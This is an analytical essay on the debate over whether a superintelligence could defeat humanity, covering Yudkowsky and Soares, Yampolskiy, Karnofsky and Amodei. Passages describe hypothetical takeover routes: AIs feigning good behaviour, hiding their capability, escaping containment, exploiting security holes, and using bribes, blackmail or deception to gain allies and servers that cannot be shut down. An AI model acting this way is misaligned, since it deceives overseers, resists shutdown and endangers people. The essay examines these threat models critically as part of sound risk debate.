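# Science-fiction scenarios and unforeseen routes of attack in the argument about AI catastrophe

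## What the dispute is about

Researchers and commentators have argued for years about whether a superintelligence, a hypothetical AI much better than the best humans at nearly every mental task, could defeat humanity, and whether anyone can say beforehand how it would do so. Some expect that such a system would win if it acted against people, and that human extinction could follow. Many others dismiss accounts of how this would happen as science fiction, mostly in essays, newsletters and interviews. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), a philosophical paper testing the sceptics' case, took the arguments it examined from the popular media because hardly any scholarly work had developed that case systematically.

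Sceptics often ask people who warn of AI catastrophe how a computer program could possibly kill everyone. If the answer is a story with dates, machines and weapons in it, the sceptic tends to call it science fiction. If the other person declines to tell a story, saying that nobody can know the details, the sceptic tends to reply that there is no argument to answer.

The psychologist Steven Pinker and the blogger Scott Alexander had a version of this exchange in public in the autumn of 2026. Alexander had helped to write *AI 2027*, a forecast that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. In one of its endings, a superintelligent AI waits until people believe they have made it safe, cures most diseases, ends poverty, and then, in mid-2030, kills almost everyone with biological weapons because people have become an obstacle to its building projects. In September, Pinker (2026) called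 most scenarios of this kind "preposterous" in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*. Alexander (2026) replied in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* that it would be satisfying to read Pinker's own words back to him on a stage and ask "Really? Really?" after each sentence. In November, Pinker (2026) began a long answer, *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, with the same two words and then quoted the extinction passage from *AI 2027*, evidently expecting most readers to find it absurd on sight.

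Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who teaches and invests in AI, had the opposite difficulty three years earlier. A public statement signed by AI pioneers including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio had just called for the world to treat extinction from AI as a priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In *Existential Risk?* (2023), Ng wrote that he did not understand how AI could lead to extinction and would ask people who thought it could. His later letter *Exaggerated fear of AI is causing real harm* described the arguments as "frustratingly vague and nonspecific". He wrote that they amounted to "it could happen", which he could not refute, just as he could not prove that radio waves from Earth will never lead hostile aliens here. Freethink's *If we're going to label AI an "extinction risk"* made the same objection to a public appeal about propaganda, lost jobs and machines that might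 replace us, saying that none of these dangers came with a specific pathway to extinction.

Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence*, gave two reasons why a satisfying story of AI catastrophe is hard to come by. First, the most persuasive case for the danger would be a detailed, checkable account of how to bring it about, but publishing that account would itself create the danger. Responsible people therefore stay vague, and critics dismiss their accounts as vague. Second, any pathway people can describe in full does not, by definition, require superhuman intelligence. This second argument may be a little too quick, since people may be able to write down a plan that no person could carry out. Nielsen added that these obstacles exist whether the fear is well founded or "total baloney", so the absence of a convincing story is weak evidence for either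 side.

### What "science fiction" can mean

The phrase covers at least three complaints, and people who use it do not always say which they have in mind.

A sceptic who calls AI catastrophe science fiction may mean that it resembles films. Machines that turn on their makers are a stock plot, and the sceptic suspects that the fear spreads easily because of this plot more than because of any evidence. The science writer Philip Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, argued in October 2026 that the AI industry has capitalised on a long cultural history of stories about intelligent machines. Pinker, in an earlier essay on the dangers of worrying about apocalypse, gave a possible psychological explanation for the fear's spread. People are poor at judging small probabilities and imagine scenarios instead, so they may worry equally about a "science-fiction plot line" and a genuine hazard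 if they can picture both as easily. Answering this complaint requires considering whether an idea's appearance in fiction is any evidence about its truth, and whether there are grounds for the belief that don't depend on films. One reply, in *Nathan Robinson's Primary Argument Against AI Risk*, is that nuclear war and extreme global warming sound like science fiction too.

The sceptic may instead mean that the story relies on technology nobody has built. Accounts of an AI victory often include microscopic factories that copy themselves, or laboratories that do decades of research in weeks. This objection is about physics and engineering. It depends on whether such machines are physically possible, how much experiment it would take to develop them, and how much of that experiment a very capable mind could skip. Films are irrelevant to these questions, and the objection doesn't apply to a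 story in which the AI uses only things that already exist.

The remaining complaint is that the story is too specific to be likely. Each step may sound reasonable by itself, but all of them have to happen, so each added step makes the whole story less likely. Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023) reproduces remarks in which Pinker made a related point. He wrote that people who worry about AI extinction build a chain of abstract reasoning, "throwing in one dubious assumption after another". To answer the objection, a defender has to explain how the story relates to the claim it illustrates. The objection is serious if the claim needs that exact sequence of events. It is much less so if the sequence is one of very many that would end the same way, though the defender then has to show that the others exist.

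Answering one of these complaints does little to answer the others. If a physicist proved that self-copying factories are possible, a story with a dozen uncertain steps would still depend on all of them. Insisting that a story is only an illustration does not help if every version of it depends on the same unbuilt machine.

A person can consistently object that the arguments are too vague, as Ng does, and that the stories are too specific. Ng wanted reasons to believe that extinction could happen, and a long story adds details without giving him those reasons. Defenders sometimes feel that no reply could satisfy both objections, since the two seem to conflict.

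### A burglar and a locked door

Some of the vocabulary comes from security work. A threat model, for example, is a defender's statement of who might attack, with what abilities, and by which routes. Suppose a homeowner fits a heavy lock to the front door. The threat model behind that choice is a passing thief with a crowbar who comes in that way.

A route of attack, or attack vector, is a particular way of getting past a defence or doing harm. For a house, the routes include the front door, the bathroom window, and a phone call from someone who claims to be from the gas company and asks when the house will be empty. If a burglar avoids the locked door and climbs through the window, the lock still works, but the owner's threat model left out the window.

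A scenario is a step-by-step story of how events could unfold, and it need not be a prediction. A friend might tell a homeowner that next Thursday, while the family is at a school concert, a man in a reflective jacket will lean a ladder against the back wall and nobody in the street will question him. The owner can fairly reply that this is very unlikely to happen next Thursday, but that does not mean the house is secure.

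A superintelligence would be like a burglar who is a better locksmith, builder, mimic and planner than anyone the owner could hire to protect the house. The comparison fails in an important way because burglars already exist, and an owner can look up how often they strike and how they usually get in. There is no such record for superintelligence, and much of the disagreement is over what can substitute for one.

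### Yudkowsky and Soares's book

In 2025 Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Nate Soares, its president, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Both sides now argue about it more than about any other single text. Its thesis is that if any group anywhere builds a superintelligence with anything like today's techniques and understanding, every person on Earth will die. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus 2025) sets out the reasoning. Engineers build a modern AI by adjusting billions of numbers until the system performs well, rather than by writing it line by line, and they don't know what the numbers collectively encode. Yudkowsky and Soares expect this process to produce goals that nobody intended and that leave little use for people.

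The chapter "We'd Lose" then considers who would win. It compares humanity to a cavalry regiment of 1825 facing a modern army. The authors expect a superintelligence to find strategies in areas of science people have not yet reached, to think thousands of times faster than a brain, and to copy itself in minutes. According to the book's online page for the chapter, one of the questions the printed version answers is whether the authors are "imagining impossible sci-fi technology".

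The middle part of the book is fiction, three chapters in which an AI named Sable escapes its makers and takes over the world. In the online supplement, *One Extinction Scenario* describes this story as one possibility among many and says it is not a prediction. *Why did you pick this setup?*, also in the supplement, says that ten stories, or a hundred, might have been more convincing, but that the authors had neither the time nor the space for them. Another supplement page, *Are you just pessimistic?*, says that "the point is the arguments, not the dire-sounding stories".

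The AI company Mechanize, in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, objected that the book offers vague theory where a reader would expect evidence, and that nearly every chapter either opens with an allegory or is itself a story. This seems a fair description of how the book is written, but it leaves open whether the theory is any good. Kraus, who is more sympathetic, found the theory vivid and intriguing but short of a knockdown argument.

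### What the dispute takes for granted

Kraus divides the book's case into three separate questions: how hard it is to give a superintelligence goals that suit people, whether one with the wrong goals would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen in the world before anyone builds one. The science-fiction dispute is about the second question. Both sides assume, for the sake of argument, that a superintelligence exists and opposes us.

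In this dispute, an AI opposes us if it pursues something we would try to stop, whether or not it hates us. AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) uses the example of orangutans. Most people wish them no harm, but people still clear their forests because they want the land.

Whether anyone will build such a system and whether it would be hostile are separate disputes. On the first, Pinker holds that intelligence is not a single quantity that can keep rising from animals to people to machines, and that every intelligent system is good at some problems and bad at others. Alexander answers that each generation of OpenAI's GPT models has been more capable than the last, and that nobody has given a compelling reason why the improvement should stop just short of the human level. A person can doubt that the system will be built, and doubt that it would be hostile,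 and still think that humanity would lose if both happened. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* comes close to this position. Its reviewer grants that a superintelligence could probably kill us, but complains that the book leaves its other premises undefended.

A little arithmetic shows how much can turn on keeping the questions apart. Suppose someone puts the chance that a superintelligence is built this century at 50 per cent, the chance that it would oppose humanity at 10 per cent, and the chance that it would then win at 95 per cent. The product is a little under 5 per cent. This person is nearly certain about the question in dispute here and still thinks that the catastrophe probably will not happen. (The figures are invented.)

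To assume that an AI is superintelligent is to assume that it has superior mental abilities, not that it has factories or an unguarded internet connection, or that it would win. If superintelligence were defined as the ability to do anything, there would be nothing left to discuss. Kraus observes that intelligence is not the same as power, and lists things that might hold a hostile system back, including tighter security at AI companies and biological laboratories, other AIs that monitor its messages, and billions of people and perhaps billions of other AI agents with an interest in stopping it.

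Even the ordinary definition varies. Yudkowsky and Soares write of an AI that exceeds every human at almost every mental task, and also of one "smarter than humanity collectively". The second is a much stronger assumption, because people rarely face an enemy one at a time. An AI that could outthink any one person might not outthink armies, universities and governments combined.

Given these assumptions, the participants hold three main positions. The first is that a superintelligence would win by a route nobody can name in advance, much as a strong chess program beats a human with moves the human cannot predict. The second, which *Stuxnet, not Skynet* illustrates, is that an AI would need no unknown science, because it could defeat governments and armies by means people already understand. Individuals could then offer almost no resistance. The third position, held by sceptics, is that the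 first two are speculation, and that their proponents have not shown that superior intelligence would lead to that much power in a world full of physical obstacles and alert opponents.

The first two positions are compatible, and Yudkowsky and Soares hold something like both. According to AI Frontiers, they think even an AI at the level of a "moderately genius human" would beat us, since it could copy itself almost at once and work without rest. Showing that the exotic technology is impossible would therefore answer only part of their case.

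## The case that the outcome can be foreseen but the route cannot

A person who barely knows the rules of chess can predict that a world champion will beat a club player, but not what the champion's next move will be. Yudkowsky's argument about superintelligence starts from this odd combination, which his short 2008 essay *Belief in Intelligence* tries to explain.

Yudkowsky imagines Garry Kasparov playing an ordinary grandmaster, Mr. G. Yudkowsky is too weak a player to tell the two apart by their moves. To guess either player's next move, he would pick whatever looked best to him, so he would make the same guess for both. His belief that Kasparov is better affects only his forecast of how the game will end, which puts most of the probability on final positions that are wins for Kasparov. There are an immense number of such positions, so the forecast is vague, but a draw or a loss for Kasparov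 would still prove it wrong.

His other example is a lift to the airport through a city the passenger has never visited. The passenger can't predict whether the car will turn left or right at the next corner, but would bet heavily on arriving. The bet is sensible only if the passenger knows that the driver wants to reach the airport, knows the city, and plans well enough to get there. The passenger doesn't need to know the city, or even where the drive begins.

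In *Unpredictability of AI*, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2019) offered a proof that nobody could predict a superintelligence's actions precisely and consistently. Anyone who could do so could make the same decisions, and would therefore be as smart as the superintelligence, which contradicts the definition of one. The proof establishes fairly little, because a person might still guess many of the actions, and it does not show who would win a conflict. Yampolskiy also allows that statistical forecasts could do better than chance.

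*Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, a page of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, extends an argument about chess to AIs that steer events in the real world. The chess program Stockfish beats every human, so its victory is easy to predict even though its moves are not. Yudkowsky and Soares expect that the smarter an AI is, the harder it will be to foresee its actions and the safer it will be to assume that it will achieve its goals.

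Confidence in Stockfish comes from a long record of games. People do extrapolate a little beyond such records. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* offers to stake its writer's life savings on AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess, against all the world's grandmasters conferring over one move a day. The writer expects AlphaZero to win a hundred games before the grandmasters win one. Nobody has held that match, but the bet seems sound because the game would still be chess, at which AlphaZero has already shown its strength. A contest between a superintelligence and humanity would be a different game with no record, so the prediction that the superintelligence would win needs a supporting argument.

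### The premises

Set out in steps, the argument looks like this:

1. A superintelligence has a goal that people would try to stop it from reaching.
2. It is much better than its human opponents at predicting what actions will lead to, and at choosing actions that lead where it wants.
3. The physical world contains many ways to defeat people, some of which depend on facts that people do not know.
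4. The superintelligence has enough access to the world, and enough time, to find one of these ways and carry it out before anyone stops it.
5. People cannot block all of the ways beforehand, because they cannot list them.

Therefore the superintelligence would almost certainly win, and nobody can say in advance how.

Both sides grant premise 1 for the sake of argument, but it supports a less specific prediction than the chess case does. A spectator knows exactly what Kasparov wants, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares think nobody can know what a superintelligence would want. They therefore cannot name its destination the way the passenger can name the airport. They can predict only that it would overcome anyone in its way.

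Premise 2 holds only if the AI is better than all its opponents combined, and better at the contest itself rather than at tests. Chess may be a misleading comparison because a thousand grandmasters playing together still make one move at a time, so their numbers help them little, but a thousand laboratories or police forces can do many things at once.

Premise 3 requires that winning routes exist. Strong chess players sometimes give weaker opponents a head start by playing without some of their own pieces, and with enough pieces gone even a champion loses to a competent amateur. The spectator who is confident of the result assumes that both sides start with the same pieces. A superintelligence would start with no body and no army, though it might have an internet connection, and much of the dispute is over how large a handicap that is.

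An AI that finds a route must also carry it out. If a plan depends on an unknown physical effect, the AI may have to run experiments to learn about the effect, and those take time and equipment. Premise 4 is false if the experiments take long enough for people to notice. Premise 5 is false if a single measure can block a whole class of routes, even if the defenders can't name every route in it. For instance, cutting the power to a computer defeats any plan that still depends on that computer.

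### Two ways to be uncontainable

In *Cognitive uncontainability*, an entry he wrote for the online reference work Arbital, Yudkowsky calls an agent cognitively uncontainable if people cannot hold all of its possible strategies in mind. He says the usual reason is that the agent is smarter than they are. Anyone who could predict every move of Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat Kasparov in 1997, could play chess as well as Deep Blue by making those moves. A less capable agent can also be uncontainable if it looks for solutions in places that people find hard to search. Surprise is therefore weak evidence of superior intelligence, and Yudkowsky suggests that most anecdotes about programs doing something unexpected involve less capable agents of this kind.

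Strong uncontainability is a further condition, in which an agent knows facts that people lack and can use them to form plans that people would not recognise as good even if they saw the plans beforehand. Yudkowsky illustrates this with a tenth-century observer who wonders how someone in the twentieth century might cool a house. The observer could think of sensible ideas, such as building somewhere cooler or diverting a stream through the living room, but would not think of an air conditioner. Even with an exact blueprint, the observer would have no reason to expect the machine to work until somebody explained how pressure affects temperature and how electricity can drive a compressor.

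The two conditions call for different defences. If an AI is uncontainable only in the ordinary way, people may fail to think of its plan but could still check it if they saw it, as an amateur can play through a grandmaster's winning line and see the checkmate. Chess illustrates only this condition, since players know all its rules. Inspection also fails against a strongly uncontainable AI, because a guard could read the whole plan and approve it without recognising the danger.

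Yampolskiy reproduces Yudkowsky's two main arguments that a superintelligence would be strongly uncontainable. The first is that some subjects, including human psychology, are complicated and only partly understood. The second is that people in the tenth century could not have contained people from the twentieth, although both had the same kind of brain, and that it would be strange if ours were the first generation to know all the laws that matter.

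A sceptic can also use this precedent, because if the brains were the same, the advantage came from a thousand years of experiment, trade and toolmaking. Yudkowsky would answer that a better brain should gain even more. That may be true, but the example only shows what a head start in knowledge can do. He would still have to show that a superintelligence could acquire such a head start quickly.

Alexander's essay on the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2025) caricatures both camps. In it, sober thinkers point out that no one can do the physically impossible, however clever they are. The speculators reply that everything looks physically impossible to someone not nearly smart enough to do it. A chimpanzee up a tree might feel safe from humans because it could never predict arrows, ladders, chainsaws or helicopters.

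Yudkowsky's position is more limited than the speculators'. He holds that an agent can be strongly uncontainable in some subjects but not in others. Chemists know the rules so well, he wrote, that no agent should be able to turn lead into gold with ordinary, non-radioactive reagents. He also asked whether the most confidence anyone could reasonably have in having contained an AI in a sealed computer, with no rich channel to the outside, was closer to 20 per cent or 80 per cent, and he left the question open. That he considered 80 per cent possible suggests he did not think containment hopeless in principle.

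### Why tic-tac-toe is different

The clearest case of containment is tic-tac-toe. The board has nine squares, a game lasts at most nine moves, and an adult can learn in an afternoon how to never lose. A superintelligence could do no better than draw against that adult, because the adult already knows a good enough reply to every move.

This is possible because the game has few enough options for a person to deal with all of them, and its rules determine what each one leads to. The rules of chess fit on a page and also determine what each move leads to, but nobody can search all the possible games. In the physical world, there are far too many possible actions to consider, and people know only some of the laws and facts that determine what follows from each.

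Yudkowsky added in the Arbital entry that the superintelligence is limited to a draw only as long as tic-tac-toe is really what it is playing. If it could make its transistors act as a radio, get onto the internet, and offer a bystander twenty thousand dollars to punch the other player in the face, it would have options outside the game. The example is silly, but any computer that plays a simple game is also a physical object in a building with people in it, so containing the program also means containing the machine.

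A richer setting does not necessarily favour the cleverer side. Stockfish is so strong partly because it can try out millions of positions in memory and be certain that a real board would behave the same way. No one can be that certain about the physical world. A new superintelligence may lack the same facts about it that people lack, and a plan that depends on unknown facts can go wrong. Premise 3 therefore gives the AI an advantage only if it can find out those facts much faster than people can.

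### "That Alien Message"

Yudkowsky's best-known attempt to make that plausible is *That Alien Message* (2008), a short story in which humanity plays the superintelligence. It is set on an Earth where the average IQ is 140 and one person in a thousand is a potential Einstein. One night the stars begin to change, one per second, each becoming exactly 256 times brighter or dimmer. The changes are timed so that the pattern makes sense only from Earth. The pattern stops after about six weeks and some four million changes.

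The best minds on the planet have ten years to study the pattern before the next batch arrives. They work out that each batch is a picture of objects in a five-dimensional space. They guess at the objects' laws of motion from the second picture and correct the guess after seeing the third. The fifth looks almost exactly as they expect. Thousands of years later, they recognise creatures with tentacles who are trying to teach them the word "rock". They conclude that their own universe is a simulation on the creatures' computer and that the creatures are not very bright.

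Humanity then hides how clever it is, and the aliens never suspect anything. It learns the aliens' psychology, persuades them to connect it to their network, reads their physics papers, and gets one of them to put together the first of several generations of tiny machines. Humanity wins three of the aliens' days after the first conversation, which for the humans is half a billion years.

The story is a reply to people who point out that there is a limit to how much anyone can learn from a given amount of data. Yudkowsky agrees, since each extra bit, a single yes or no, can be expected to rule out at most half of the remaining possibilities. But he thinks people wrongly infer from the existence of a limit that it must be near what they are used to. A supernova's power output is also limited, he remarks, but a fireproof suit won't protect anyone from it. Just before this, he had claimed that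 an ideal reasoner with a webcam would be considering general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame of a falling apple. A reader of the newsletter Understanding AI cited that claim as the prime example of people overstating what intelligence can do by itself.

The story is weak evidence because Yudkowsky chose the size of the gap. Half a billion years in three days is a speed advantage of about sixty billion to one, on top of the advantage in talent. The humans also don't learn everything about the alien universe from the pictures. After they make contact, they learn the rest by reading about experiments the aliens have already done. The story does refute one bad argument, that a mind in a box can learn only a little because it has little data, but it doesn't show how close a real superintelligence could come to the theoretical limit.

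### Hard calls and easy calls

In the book, Yudkowsky and Soares divide predictions into hard calls and easy calls. *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?*, Quirk's mostly favourable review, quotes the passage. They argue that an outcome can be an easy call even when the route to it is a hard one. Anyone can predict that your lottery ticket will not win without knowing which numbers will come up. An ice cube dropped into hot water will certainly melt, although nobody can calculate where each of its molecules will be ten minutes later. They write that how a superintelligence would attack is a hard call, but that its ability to defeat humanity "looks to us like a very easy call".

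The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge argued in 1993 that greater-than-human intelligence puts "an opaque wall across the future", beyond which people can foresee nothing. Among the replies Yampolskiy collects, the philosopher Nick Bostrom expected a superintelligence to spread through space at a good fraction of the speed of light, whatever else it did. Michael Nielsen thought that people could at least use the laws of physics to exclude some futures. Yudkowsky and Soares belong with these critics of Vinge, since they claim to know who would win the contest, though not how.

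The ice cube and chess examples are predictable for different reasons. An ice cube melts without anyone steering it, because practically all the arrangements its molecules could reach are liquid, and we can use physics to count them. The outcome of a chess game is predictable because a strong player steers towards positions that would be rare if the players moved at random. A forecast that a superintelligence would win is like the chess prediction, so the near-certainty that ice will melt does not support it.

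*The problem* (2025), from Yudkowsky and Soares's institute, uses a similar counting argument for a related claim. It argues that our ignorance of what a superintelligence would do is no ground for optimism, because most of the goals it might have, and most of the states of the world it might aim for, would leave no room for people. This is a good reason not to treat ignorance as a fifty-fifty chance, but getting a probability from "most" requires knowing how likely each possibility is. There is no agreed way to assign those likelihoods to the goals of machines, as there is in physics for molecules.

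Quirk searched the book for the phrase "easy call" and found it applied to predictions that anyone can check, such as that Stockfish will beat you. It was also applied to the claims that a superintelligence will not dutifully serve its makers and that it will use up the Earth and leave no survivors. Quirk agreed that a superintelligence could defeat humanity, was less persuaded that it would choose to, and thought the comparison with physics hinted at unearned confidence. To its credit, the book includes an easy call that failed. When an airliner broke up in the air in 1972, anyone would have predicted that the flight attendant Vesna Vulović would die, but she survived.

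### Twenty routes at 5 per cent each

Quirk also saw why readers resist the chapter on who would win. Yudkowsky and Soares describe several routes, only one of which has to work, but a reader who finds one of them ridiculous may forget the others. A disjunctive argument holds that an outcome is likely because any one of many routes would produce it, and simple arithmetic shows how strong such an argument can be.

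Suppose that a superintelligence has twenty possible routes to victory and that each has a 5 per cent chance of working. (The numbers are invented.) Suppose also that the routes are independent, which means that learning that one has failed would tell you nothing about the rest. The chance that a given route fails is 0.95, so the chance that all twenty fail is 0.95 multiplied by itself twenty times, or about 36 per cent. The chance that at least one works is what remains:

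1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 0.64, or 64 per cent.

A sceptic could be right to call every single route very unlikely and still be wrong to feel safe.

If the routes instead all depend on the same thing, such as the AI's ability to deceive its operators for a month, they succeed or fail together. The AI's chance of victory with twenty routes is then 5 per cent, the same as with one, and adding a hundred more of the same sort would not change it.

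Real cases probably lie between these two. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that superior intelligence can overcome alert human opposition, and that if it can, each route has a 50 per cent chance of working. Each route still has a 5 per cent chance overall, but the chance that at least one works is now just under 10 per cent, because there is a 90 per cent chance that all the routes fail for the same reason.

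A defender who answers doubts about one route by pointing to the number of others is assuming that each route's chance of success is nearly independent of the rest. Critics object that their main doubts usually apply to many routes at once. Slow experiments would delay every plan that needs new science, and other AIs watching the network could detect any plan that uses it. A failed attempt may also put people on guard and spoil later attempts, in which case their chances are not independent either.

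Yudkowsky and Soares have a reasonable answer, though it changes the argument. They also think that one common factor affects every route, the ability of the mind choosing among them, and they expect it to favour the AI. A burglar who understands locks, alarms and people is more likely to succeed at every door and window, and would not pick one at random. On this view, 5 per cent is too low for the best route. But the argument then depends mainly on premises 2 and 4, about the AI's ability and its opportunity to use it, and much less on the number of routes. Counting routes is a good reply to someone who says "that particular plan would fail", but a poor one to someone who doubts that thinking alone gets a machine so far.

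### A quiz show, and the speed of light

In 2026 Yudkowsky published a comic quiz show left over from his 2024 drafts of the book. A host asks two contestants, Soberskeptic and Oldhand, whether a superintelligence could do various surprising things. Soberskeptic complains that nobody can grade the answers, because nobody has ever observed a superintelligence, so the host asks mostly about things that have already happened. For example, the host asks whether it could read a secret key from a device's power light, or send a radio signal from a computer stripped of its antenna. Soberskeptic keeps saying no or expecting a trick, and the host keeps citing security researchers who have done it. Other rounds cover the smallest factory that could copy itself, where the host's example is a tree, and what a clever talker could do to a human mind.

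Oldhand explains the quiz's purpose near the end. The quiz is almost entirely about what clever people, and in one case natural selection, have done from very restricted starting positions, rather than what superintelligences could do. Yudkowsky wants to break people's habit of concluding with great confidence that something is impossible because they cannot see how to do it.

The quiz works quite well against that habit, but it could not measure how often the habit misleads people, because the host picked questions where the confident "no" was wrong. A fair test would also include the many feats that experts thought impossible and that nobody has managed since. Soberskeptic partly notices this when he accuses the host of opening with a provable example to make people accept stranger things later.

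Soberskeptic and Oldhand reverse their usual positions when the host asks whether a superintelligence could cross astronomical distances much faster than light, without first sending a receiver ahead at a slower speed. Soberskeptic keeps an open mind, since physics has changed before and may change again. Oldhand says no, and the host agrees. This astonishes Soberskeptic, who had thought Oldhand's whole position was that superintelligences can do anything "because magic".

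Oldhand's two grounds are that the best current physics rules such travel out and that the sky looks empty. If every two parents have four children every hundred years, their numbers double each century, and a hundred doublings turn one couple into more than 10^30 people. With fast enough ships, a single species that behaved like this would have filled the universe. Yet nobody has mined the asteroids or wrapped the visible stars in solar panels. Aliens might be hiding or might not want to spread, but this would have to be true of practically every species that ever arose.

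The host also argues from timing. The Sun seems to have formed early compared with all the stars that could ever support life. That would make sense if spreading civilisations eventually take over the later stars, so that new species like ours can arise only early on. If faster-than-light travel were possible, the takeover would happen sooner, and we should find ourselves in a younger universe, orbiting a star that formed even earlier.

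Several readers who accepted the conclusion disliked this argument for it. Their most important objection was that the sky could be empty because life almost never begins, which would leave nobody to build faster ships even if they were possible. Defenders replied that if life were so rare, we should expect to find ourselves in a much older universe, where life had had more time to begin. A commenter pointed out that the two effects could cancel, since fast travel would make us expect a younger universe and rare life an older one. A universe of middling age is therefore compatible with both being true or neither.

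Another commenter objected to treating ourselves as a random draw from everyone who might ever exist. Imagine a species in which each generation is ten times larger than the last, until all of them die. By the same reasoning, every member should conclude that it probably belongs to the final generation. Someone replied that most of them would be right. Another objection was that the Sun is early only if red dwarfs, which are small, dim stars that burn for far longer, can support complex life. There are good reasons to doubt that they can, and the Sun is not unusual among yellow stars. Much of the argument would also not apply to a drive that could reach the next star but not the next galaxy.

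These objections are strong enough to leave the argument from timing with little weight. The argument from physics does not depend on it.

### Which limits count

A critic can therefore fairly ask how Yudkowsky decides which limits to accept. He accepts that nothing travels faster than light, that chemistry cannot make gold from lead, and that nobody can beat a competent player at tic-tac-toe, but he rejects the limits that Soberskeptic keeps proposing, for example that a camera could not pick up such faint flickers.

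In all of these answers, a limit counts if it follows from a well-tested law, or a complete search, that covers every possible method. It does not count if it rests on somebody's failure to think of a method, or on a simplified description of a device. Chemical reactions rearrange electrons without changing the nucleus, so no reagent will let the alchemist make gold. But someone who says "I can't see how a camera would do that" has ruled out, at most, the methods they have considered.

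Soberskeptic's complaint that physics may change applies to this principle too, though less than one might expect. New theories usually keep the old ones' successful predictions, and they can forbid things the old ones allowed, as Einstein's relativity did by adding a speed limit that Newton's mechanics lacked.

The harder cases are obstacles that physics does not impose but that a superintelligence would still have to overcome. No physical law requires an experiment to take a year, a factory to have suppliers, or a plan to fail when people notice it. Most of the sceptics' obstacles are of this kind, and they add expense and delay. Physics permitted air conditioners in the tenth century, but a genius with the blueprint would still have needed copper pipe, a compressor and a supply of electricity. The principle identifies only what a superintelligence could never do. Premise 4 depends on which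 of the remaining things it could do before somebody stopped it.

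## The case that known means would be enough

The argument from unforeseeable routes usually assumes a large gap in intelligence between AIs and people. Holden Karnofsky argued that humanity could lose without one in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 essay on his blog Cold Takes. He supposed that AIs would be about as capable as people, and would be dangerous because they outnumbered people and owned more.

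He used "defeat" to mean that AIs could kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone. He set aside the question of why they would want to, and asked readers to imagine that "for some weird reason" people keep building AIs that work together to overthrow humanity.

### Counting the copies

Developing an AI takes far more computing than running it afterwards, so the hardware that produced one human-level AI could run a great many copies. Karnofsky estimated how many with figures from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra. He imagined an AI, arriving around 2036, that can do anything a person working remotely from a computer can do. He assumed that training it takes 10^30 basic arithmetic operations and that each copy then needs 10^14 operations a second:

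10^30 ÷ 10^14 = 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million years.

Whoever trained the AI could therefore use the same computing power to run about 300 million copies of it for a year. That is more than a thousand times the staff of Google or Intel, more than a hundred times the US armed forces including reserves, and around 6 per cent of the world's working-age population.

The number of copies depends entirely on the ratio between the two assumptions. Karnofsky assumes that running a copy takes a tenth of the computing power in the report's central estimate, and using that estimate instead would give 30 million copies. He maintains that his total is still too low, because the report's central assumptions together would give a higher one. Counting operations also leaves out memory and the connections between chips, which can limit how many copies a real data centre runs. But the argument can hold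 even if the total is wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, since 30 million skilled workers who never sleep would still be a formidable workforce.

The number of copies would also grow. They could do the work of well-paid scientists, engineers and financial traders, and use their earnings to rent more hardware. They could also research ways to run more copies on the hardware they already had. Karnofsky thought this could quickly lead to a population of billions.

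### Money, allies and somewhere safe

The obvious objection is that people would switch off the servers. Karnofsky agrees that this would hinder the AIs, and much of his essay is about how they might get round it. They would need what he calls an "AI headquarters", a property where they could run servers and factories without anyone shutting them down.

He expects companies to run AIs in huge numbers, because they are profitable, and to put them in charge of vehicles, robots and perhaps military drones. Companies would thus do most of the early work of a takeover for hostile AIs. The AIs would mostly behave well during this time, just as people planning a revolution avoid isolated attacks that are bound to fail. The hostile AI in *AI 2027* also mostly behaves well at this stage.

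Meanwhile, the AIs would recruit human allies through bribes, blackmail, deception, or an honest promise of better treatment once they were in charge. An ally could rent servers and buy land under their own name, and the authorities would see only a person's property. AIs might also exploit security holes in a company's computers and use the machines for themselves while appearing to work for the company. AI systems have since become good at finding such holes. From a secure site, they could earn money, build equipment and develop weapons until governments hesitated to attack them, as governments now hesitate to attack some quite small countries.

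Karnofsky thinks that keeping the number of AIs low would not remove the danger. A single AI that broke into enough servers to copy itself could find a few allies and start earning money. To outsiders, this might look like a group of people renting computers for a trading business.

He does not insist on any of these details. He asks readers to picture a huge and fast-growing population of skilled humans on another planet, trying to bring down civilisation using only the internet. He thinks most people would find that alarming, and that they should find the same number of AIs without bodies alarming for the same reasons.

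The argument depends heavily on the assumption that the AIs co-operate. Some people expect rival companies' AIs to keep one another in check. Karnofsky answers that what matters is the total number and resources of AIs compared with those of humans. That is true only if nearly all the AIs are on the same side. If half of them stayed loyal, the hostile half would face opponents as numerous and quick as itself. Both sides of this dispute grant that an AI opposes us, but Karnofsky also assumes that hundreds of millions of AIs from different makers would join the same conspiracy, and his essay does little to support this.

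### "A country of geniuses in a datacenter"

Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, gave a reason to expect AIs to go wrong together in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026). He pointed out that AI companies use broadly similar training methods, which may fail in similar ways, and that nearly all the systems in use might derive from a few underlying models.

Amodei's essay is about what he calls "powerful AI", which is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and can do anything that a person can do through a computer. He expects that the hardware used to train it could run millions of copies, each working ten to a hundred times as fast as a person, and he calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". A million copies at those speeds would do the work of 10 to 100 million people. This estimate is not far from Karnofsky's, though Amodei based his on the size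 of the computer clusters that companies were planning for about 2027.

Amodei then asks what a national security adviser should think if a real country of 50 million such geniuses appeared somewhere in 2027. The adviser would ask, among other things, whether the country was hostile and whether it could dominate the world through weapons, cyberattacks, influence or manufacturing. Amodei thinks it would have "a fairly good shot at taking over the world" if it chose to. He answers the objection that the geniuses would have no bodies by saying that they could take control of existing robots and vehicles or design new ones, and that people already do a lot on behalf of people they have never met.

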